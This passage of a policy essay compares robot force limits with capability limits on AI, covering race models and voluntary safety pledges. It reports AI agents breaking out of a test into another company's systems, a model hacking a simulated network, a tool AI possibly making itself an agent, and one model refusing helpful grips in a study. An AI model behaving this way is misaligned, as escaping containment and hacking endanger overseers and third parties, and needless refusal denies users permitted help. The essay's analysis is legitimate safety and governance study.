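| The body part may be clamped | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| The arm may hit the face | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Always assuming the worst case limits the arm to about 5% of the speed it could otherwise reach near a hand. According to Zanella and colleagues, many small manufacturers accept this because systems that track people are still immature and a fixed limit is simple and cheap.

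At 2.21 m/s the arm covers a metre in under half a second, and at 0.10 m/s it takes ten seconds. Whether the difference matters depends on the job. Suppose the arm has to travel 4 m to fetch the next part while a machine cuts the previous one. At the lowest speed the trip takes 40 seconds, which causes no delay if the machine needs two minutes for each part. The same arm would be too slow for a packing line where a new box arrives every five seconds.

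A force limit slows an arm more when it carries a heavy load, because the load increases the arm's effective mass. The empty Franka has an effective mass of about 5.5 kg. If a stronger arm with the same effective mass picked up a 10 kg part, its speed limit near a clamped body part would fall by 40%. Force-limited arms are mostly built for light work anyway. The UR5, for example, carries up to 5 kg, while the largest conventional arms can lift more than two tonnes.

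Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *PRO-MIND* that force limiting takes no account of distance, so it can slow an arm down even when the nearest worker is far away. They think companies leave much of the potential of collaborative robots unused because it is hard to combine safety and comfort with fast production.

Sensors could recover much of the lost speed. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot arm could move more than ten times as fast if sensors showed that it could only hit, say, someone's arm or torso, and that the person had room to recoil. But the person would then be safe only as long as the sensors worked.

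### Why companies buy them anyway

Sales of collaborative robots have grown despite these drawbacks. The International Federation of Robotics' *how robots work alongside humans* reports that companies installed 57,040 of them worldwide in 2023, or 10.5% of all industrial robots installed that year. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, which lists the federation among its sources, puts the share at nearly 12% in 2024.

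The share in 2025 is less clear. Omdia's count of nearly 150,000 collaborative robots would be about a quarter of the roughly 600,000 installations in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The share is unlikely to have doubled in a year, so the two organisations probably count different machines. By any of these figures, most buyers still choose a conventional robot.

According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026), collaborative robots made up 19.6% of the robots ordered in North America in 2025 but 10.7% of the revenue. These 7,212 collaborative robots cost $241 million, or about $33,000 each. The same percentages imply that the other robots averaged about $68,000 each, and their buyers usually have to pay for a fence as well.

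IFR, which represents the industry, says that collaborative robots are easy to program, sometimes by guiding the arm by hand, and that most need no additional safety measures, though this leaves out the contact measurements. IFR's *Collaborative Robots* lists typical jobs such as assembly, packaging, inspection and loading machines. Many of these need little force. Holding up a 2 kg part takes about 20 N, a seventh of the limit for sustained force on a person's hand.

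Many small companies were probably choosing between a slow robot and no robot at all. Zanella and colleagues cite studies in which people working with robots took up to 50% less time on a task than people working without them. For a small workshop, that comparison matters much more than how fast the arm could move behind a fence.

These robots also lack good control more than they lack strength. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) say in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* that a shortage of good control methods increasingly restricts the robots' usefulness, more than motor performance does. They checked 324 AI models for controlling robots against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them.

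This finding is a problem for the analogy because a force limit removes something many robots can spare, whereas a capability limit on an AI removes what its customers pay for. The capability limit could still sacrifice little usefulness, but only if customers need less capability than it takes to do serious harm.

### Is there room between useful and dangerous?

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz imagines a space with one dimension for each ability an AI could have. He calls part of this space the "Goldilocks zone". An AI in the zone is capable enough to deliver much of the benefit that people hope to get from superintelligence, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. Mateusz expects such an AI to be very good at some things and poor at others, so each one would be useful in only a few fields.

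One of his examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It has to read papers, design experiments and correct them when they go wrong. It doesn't need to be good at persuading people or know how to copy itself to another computer, so a drug company would lose little if its developers left those abilities out.

His example of a software engineer is less convincing. This AI would write and test programs but be unable to deliberately add a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Anyone who can program a login page that accepts the right password can also program one that accepts a second, secret password, so it is hard to see how an AI could have the first ability without the second.

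Mateusz acknowledges that in some fields, the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. He calls these fields "high-risk", thinks they are common, and gives medical research, self-driving cars and psychotherapy as examples. He also leaves open whether the Goldilocks zone exists.

His evidence that one ability can be weak while others are strong is mixed. In early 2025, a model that could answer PhD-level questions still couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe. But developers try to fix weaknesses like that, so they aren't reliable safety limits. He also mentions people with dyslexia or dyscalculia, who struggle with reading or arithmetic but are otherwise as intelligent as anyone. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that many abilities have something in common.

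There are better reasons to think that customers often don't need the best AI. Companies sell smaller, cheaper versions of their leading models, which they would have little reason to do if every customer needed the most capable one. The researchers who met in Singapore similarly recommended matching the model to the job.

Even a cap at today's level of ability would leave a lot to gain, because AI keeps getting cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They expect this to automate a great deal of mental work even if the best models don't improve.

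Harmful tasks would get cheaper too. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network for $168. If the price fell fourfold each year for six years, the same break-in would cost about four cents. A cap at today's level would preserve much of the benefit, but it is probably already too high for hacking.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Limiting an AI's independence can make it much less useful, even if it keeps all its knowledge. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "Tool AI", which would work out the best action and show it to a person, who would decide whether to take it. Google Maps does this when it suggests a route.

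The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that tools like this would lose to agents. Having a person carry out or approve each step slows the AI down, so a company that lets its AI act alone has an advantage. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because an AI that can act can choose which data to collect and which experiments to try.

The delay from human approval alone can be large. Suppose an agent needs 360 steps for a job and takes ten seconds over each, so it finishes in an hour. If a person spends 30 seconds approving every step, the job takes four hours, three of which are that person's time. People can avoid most of this delay by approving steps without reading them, as some users of coding agents may already do.

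Human approval also takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI improves. Suppose a project involves 90 hours of work and 10 hours of human checks, so the checks take a tenth of the time. If an AI does the work 30 times as fast, the project takes 13 hours and the checks take more than three quarters of that. Genewein and colleagues expect the tasks that still require people to become bottlenecks in this way, which increases the pressure to automate them too.

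Mateusz raises two more problems with Tool AI. The difference between a tool and an agent is vague, so companies could follow the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. And a sufficiently intelligent tool might try to turn itself into an agent, since being able to act helps with almost any goal.

Mateusz's alternative is to let an AI act on its own within a narrow field. The drug-discovery assistant could run a series of experiments without waiting for someone to copy its instructions into a machine. This would save much of the time lost with a pure tool, although he still wants a trusted person or a non-AI system to check that each experiment is safe. The arrangement resembles a strong robot behind a fence as much as a weak one in the open, because its safety depends heavily on the boundary around the field.

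### When help and harm need the same ability

A limit reduces usefulness most when the useful ability and the harmful one are the same. This can happen with force, because a robot that cares for people has to touch them on purpose and sometimes push quite hard.

Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) studied this in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, using three AI models that can interpret images. They gave the models a picture and asked how a robot should push or twist, in which direction and for how long. Three tasks were helpful: setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making the first cut of an operation on the stomach. The other three were breaking a wrist, strangling a neck and stabbing a man.

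In half of the 1,800 queries, the researchers added Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human or letting one come to harm through inaction. They also told the model to stop if its answer might break this law. In a second experiment of 360 queries, they asked how hard a robot should grip someone's wrist or neck. The table shows how often the models gave a force.

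| Type of request | Without the added rule | With the added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful push or twist | 53% | 19% |
| Helpful push or twist | 50% | 38% |
| Harmful grip | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful grip | 91% | 45% |

The rule reduced harm, but it also prevented about a quarter of the helpful pushes and twists and half of the helpful grips. The loss varied by task. The models planned the neck massage as often as before, but planned the surgical cut in 30% of queries, down from 49%.

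The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of helpful grips fell from 73% to zero, while GPT 4.1 Mini's stayed at 100%. The three models together gave one harmful grip in 60 queries. So the loss of helpful grips wasn't inevitable, and at least one model could tell a helpful grip from a harmful one in these few tasks.

These experiments are limited evidence. No robot carried out the plans, and a plan to push or twist counted as helpful if its force was large enough, whether or not it would have set the wrist properly. The models are also far behind today's. Most importantly, the safeguard was a written instruction, which makes a model less likely to use force without reducing its ability to do so.

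An actual force limit would be more reliable but also cruder. It depends on how hard the robot presses, not why, so it applies equally to a firm massage and an attempt to strangle someone with the same force. If setting a broken wrist takes more force than the limit allows, the robot can't do it, however good its judgment is.

Some tasks that involve touching a person need very little force. *ContactRL* (2025) describes a robot that took objects directly from a person's palm and kept the contact force below 10 N in every trial. This is far below the 140 N limit for a hand, so the limit doesn't make the robot less useful for this task.

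But a light touch isn't always enough. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) compares several ways of controlling a care robot. The gentlest had a median peak force of only 1.46 N, and its movements were often too weak to push a limb or scrub skin. A force limit didn't cause this, since even the face can take 65 N, but the result does show that low contact force is a poor measure of how well a robot cares for someone.

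Xie and colleagues want safeguards that prevent harm but still allow useful force, particularly for elderly people who need care at night. They also argue that robots will sometimes have to exceed their safety thresholds to learn. That may be true of a person learning to give a massage, but accepting that risk is a lot to ask of a frail patient, and a robot could do much of its early practice on a dummy.

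Hacking shows the same problem even more clearly, because defenders and attackers both have to find a security flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Making an AI worse at finding flaws therefore makes it less useful to both. Developers can still restrict who uses the AI and which systems it can reach.

### Where a limit is cheap and where it removes the point

A limit reduces usefulness very little when the job doesn't need the dangerous ability. A mathematics tutor doesn't need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, and an agent that sorts invoices doesn't need permission to pay them. Even a limit on general ability has little effect on work that an ordinary model already does well. If an ordinary model can summarize a meeting correctly, a much more capable model can't improve the summary much.

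A limit also takes away little usefulness when a job has to wait for something slower, as with the arm that fetches parts for a machine with a two-minute cycle. If a laboratory has to grow cells for a week before it can see the result of an experiment, it loses little by having a person spend an hour checking the AI's plan for the next one. An hour-long check would make an AI service useless if it had to stop fraudulent payments within seconds.

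Frontier research is different because it aims to do what nobody has done before. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A cap that kept AI at the level of a competent professional would have prevented much of this. A limit on one subject would prevent less research, since a model can study fluids without knowing any virology. But cryptography relies on mathematics, so removing a model's ability to break codes would probably also damage its ability to prove theorems.

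Developers can't make a surgical robot safe by removing its ability to cut a patient, because it needs that ability to operate. In Mateusz's example of an AI surgeon, safety comes mainly from checks. The AI tests its plan on a digital model of the patient's body, displays the likely results before it moves, and hands over to a human surgeon when it is very uncertain and a mistake could be disastrous. The developers could still leave out knowledge unrelated to medicine, but the patient's safety during surgery would depend on oversight.

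Security work is the hardest case, because a defender's ability matters only relative to the attacker's. Genewein and colleagues note that people may need the most capable models in adversarial situations even if cheaper ones are good enough elsewhere. If a bank's AI can find 90 of the 100 flaws in its software, the bank may be safe from an attacker whose AI finds the easiest 80, but not from one whose AI finds 95. Limiting the bank's AI weakens its security only slightly if the attacker's AI has the same limit, but could weaken it a great deal if it doesn't.

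## Do voluntary limits survive competition?

AI companies have the same problem with competitors as the bank has with attackers. A voluntary limit, which a company sets for itself and can legally lift, may therefore last only until a rival goes ahead.

### A race that the least careful team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a simple model. Several teams want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which here means its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

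For example, a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.1. A rival with a capability of 0.4 and a safety level of 0.2 scores 0.2. The rival wins, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

Three other quantities affect how careful the teams are:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
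- **µ** is the importance of skill. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is high, a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The calculation is shortest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen safety level s, and one considers lowering its level by a small amount ε.

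1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team gains εse/µ.
3. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.
4. The team has no reason to change when the gain equals the cost, which gives **s = µ/(en)**, or 1 if that is lower.

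When µ and e both equal 1 and there are two teams, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance is 80%. The table shows other cases, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
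| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in every row, although adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. The title of a 2026 study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests a similar effect.

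Armstrong and colleagues don't work out what happens if one team insists on full safety whatever its rivals do, but their model can be extended to cover this. Take two teams with µ = e = 1 and no information. If one team commits to full safety, the other's best choice of safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut as many corners to win. The risk falls from 50% to 12%, whereas it would fall only to 44% if the other team stayed at 0.5. The careful team benefits too, because although it wins a third of the time instead of half, its AI now always works instead of working half the time.

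With five teams, the other four still have to race each other, so they choose 0.25 and the risk falls only from 80% to 75%. The careful team wins about once in 5,000 races. So one company's restraint could reduce the risk a lot in a race between two, if its rival believed it, but very little in a race among many.

### Why a lab would refuse a delay that everyone wants

A newer model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), deals with speed instead of precautions. Each AI lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they would take 69 months,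 with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

These numbers are illustrative, so the explanation for the gap is more useful than its size. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how much an early arrival matters so that the model would produce the assumed speed.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25% per month of delay, which makes up for receiving profits later. A racing lab requires 8.3%. It bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, which raises the requirement by 0.5 points, and it could lose the market to a rival, which adds another 7.5. If a month's delay reduced the hazard by 5%, the three labs would accept it under a common rule, but each would reject it while racing.

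A voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. If only one lab slowed down, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the industry would get only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

Some philosophers dispute that racing is rational. The case for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing also increases the risks to the racer, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a well-informed company or government would hold back out of self-interest.

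But this helps only if the people in charge agree about the risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable, and that racing is likely to encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

### How carmakers kept and bent their limits

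Carmakers have tried voluntary limits on quantities that are almost as easy to measure as force. Around 1989, when road deaths in Japan had risen above 10,000 a year, Japanese manufacturers agreed not to sell cars there with more than 280 metric horsepower (about 276 US horsepower).

Japanese carmakers kept to the 280-horsepower limit on paper for about 15 years. Their brochures listed exactly 280 horsepower for quite different sports cars, although some had more. Tuners often measured well over 300 from Nissan's Skyline GT-R. The agreement didn't cover exports, so Toyota's Supra had 280 horsepower in Japan and 320 in the United States. Foreign manufacturers had never joined. In 2004 the Japanese manufacturers dropped the limit, and Honda brought out a 300-horsepower Legend.

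BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi began limiting their fastest cars to 250 km/h in the late 1980s, when environmentalists wanted a general speed limit on the autobahn. Porsche did not join the agreement, which never formally ended. Many cars still stop accelerating at 250 km/h, but the companies now charge some customers to raise the limit. BMW, for example, sells a package for its sports models that allows about 300 km/h and includes driver training.

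Both agreements lasted longer than one would expect from the race models. They had the advantage that only a few companies had to agree, and each was fairly easy to watch. The companies also had reason to fear that the government would step in if they did nothing. The limits took little away from customers, since hardly anyone can drive at 250 km/h for long, even in Germany.

The agreements also show how a limit can weaken without anybody openly breaking it. The Japanese companies understated their engines' power, and the German companies sold faster driving as an optional extra. The German limit was easy to remove for customers who paid, because it was set in the car's software and the engine was no weaker. A strong robot arm that software keeps slow is limited in the same way.

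Neither limit was low enough to protect people the way a robot's force limit does. A car can easily kill a pedestrian with 276 horsepower, or even with 76. The companies chose limits they found acceptable, whereas robot engineers based theirs on what causes pain and injury.

### What AI companies promise if a rival goes ahead

The best-known voluntary limit in AI was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which committed the company not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026, less than two and a half years later.

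Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is close to the argument of the race models. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others moved on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

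The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, Anthropic plans to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to following all its recommendations alone.

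Anthropic still promises to delay development or release if necessary in two situations:

- **It is clearly ahead.** It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead.
- **All its close competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic would then do at least as much to reduce risk as they do.

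These promises cover few cases. "Highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. A clear lead also seems unlikely, since the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were two points apart on Epoch AI's index in September. Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In other cases, Anthropic states only an intention to strongly consider pausing.

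The employee who led the drafting defends the change in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the new version reduces risk better and that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless.

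The extended race model gives both sides some support. With five teams, a single careful one hardly reduces the risk, which supports Anthropic's position. But with two teams, restraint works because the rival believes it will last, and a company that has withdrawn one promise will have more trouble convincing rivals to believe the next. Anthropic gave up the limit in anticipation of competition that might weaken it, and acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

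OpenAI made its own exception earlier. Under its 2023 framework, it could release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but lets OpenAI adjust them if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception when OpenAI introduced it.

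The conditions are sensible for one company but work less well if everyone adopts them. One careless developer could then lower all the others' standards to slightly above its own. Each company that lowered its safeguards would also add to the existing danger, making it easier for the next to argue that its own change made little difference.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. All three companies' limits can therefore change with what competitors do. A robot manufacturer can't do this with the force limit for contact with a person's hand, which stays at 140 N even if a rival sells an arm that presses with 200 N.

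### When companies did hold back

Companies have sometimes held back even though it put them at a disadvantage. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, the first time it had done so over safety. Its agents had recently broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Separately, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, and that framework had committed the company to a pause.

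*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. New monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. OpenAI paused even though it could have argued that its rivals would use the time to catch up.

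This is evidence that a voluntary limit can work, though the pause was short, and smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI had also just suffered an embarrassing security failure, which gave it reasons to stop that had little to do with its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and described the stronger safeguards it would use for the release. The limit delayed the model and made its release more careful, but the model still had the dangerous ability.

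In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam. Two computer science graduates published their own replica in August, and OpenAI released the original in November. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but the episode showed that one company can't withhold a model for long if others know how to build it.

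The cryptographic results of December 2026 are a stronger case. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping people develop new attacks.

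Withholding a finding is easier than withholding a product. Neither company could have sold these attacks legally, and both depend on the same cryptography as everyone else. They also acted together, so neither had to worry that the other would publish first. Still, two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the weak algorithms, and both companies have brought forward their own replacements to the first half of 2027.

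Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These are welcome priorities for a company that sells AI agents, but the code governs how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so it isn't a capability limit. Competition hasn't tested the code yet, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

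### Why the robot limits held

ISO's force limits have not been weakened in ten years, even when the main robot standard was revised. Robot manufacturers also compete hard, so competition alone doesn't explain the difference.

The law is the most obvious part of the explanation. A company can't legally sell a robot in the European Union unless the robot meets the safety requirements for machinery. ISO standards are voluntary, but since 7 September 2026 the new robot standards have been harmonised, which means the EU officially recognises them as a way to comply. A manufacturer that ignored them would have to prove by other means that its robot was safe, and authorities can order an unsafe machine off the market. The same rules apply to imports, which the Japanese horsepower limit did not cover.

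Liability and insurance add to the pressure. A manufacturer may have to compensate a worker injured by a defective robot, and a recognised standard makes it much easier for the worker's lawyer to show what a safe robot would have done. In Germany, the accident insurers behind DGUV's guide also pay for injured workers' treatment and pensions, so they lose money if the limits are too loose. They can also send inspectors into factories to check robots with a force gauge, without having to trust the manufacturer.

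Competition also helps the force limit. Many customers buy a force-limited arm to avoid needing a fence, so an arm that exceeded the limits would lose its main selling point in these workplaces. The customer also has a reason to care about the limits because the people the arm might hurt are its own employees. In Gan's terms, much less of the hazard falls on outsiders.

The force limits have held as rules, but workplaces may not always follow them. The law has also never limited how strong a robot may be, so anyone who needs a stronger arm can buy one and put a fence around it. The force limit might have been much less durable if it had applied to every factory robot, which is closer to what some people propose for AI.

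### What could give an AI limit the same backing

The law is beginning to cover AI companies' safety promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow the safety framework it must publish. Robot manufacturers don't choose their own force limits, but an AI developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

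Companies can also keep their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as California's in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU's code of practice, while its older framework still contains voluntary practices that go beyond the law.

The US federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding.

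Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In the model, more safety work reduces the risk but also encourages labs to go faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. Making the accord binding would therefore improve safety without ending the race.

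Liability for AI is also getting stricter in Europe. A new EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. This should encourage developers to prevent ordinary accidents. It would do less to prevent catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an AI company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, at least 95% of the cost would fall on other people. Insurers can't pay out more than they own either, and they have no long record of claims to base prices on.

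Law in one country also has limited reach when developers elsewhere publish their models' weights. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, so if a company leaves a dangerous ability out of its model, people may soon be able to download another model that has it. The delay still gives defenders some time, which helps more with software flaws than with biological viruses. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so liability may not cover all of these models.

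Gan finds that, in theory, if every lab published all its findings at once, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late, keep some research to themselves and have foreign rivals. Releasing a finished model's weights also falls far short of such full disclosure.

This leaves agreements between states. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it.

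Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, objected that such a vague statement couldn't be turned into policy. It doesn't explain how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it, or who would enforce the ban. Any institution with the power to stop every AI project in the world could abuse that power. These are serious problems for a law, but a short public statement can reasonably leave them to the law's drafters. MIRI's draft treaty addresses some of them by having states limit training runs and track chips.

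The treaty would depend on inspection, as robot limits do. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how capable everyone is makes a disaster more likely when the race is fierce, and inspections might reveal those capabilities. Ideally, inspectors would confirm how many chips each side was using for training without disclosing how good its models were. Hiding everything wouldn't work because, as Armstrong and colleagues also note, secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs.

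Some AI companies now say they want this kind of coordination. After the August pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining joint action by the leading labs with government incentives, monitoring and international cooperation, and says more concrete proposals will follow. A company that expects to lose a race by slowing down alone has a good reason to ask for a rule that slows everyone. It would also have a reason to prefer a rule that preserved its lead, so governments shouldn't leave the details to the companies.

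At first, a treaty would mainly need the signatures of the few states that have, or could soon obtain, enough chips to train the most capable models. As long as dangerous models still take many chips to train, the problem looks more like the race with two teams than the one with five.
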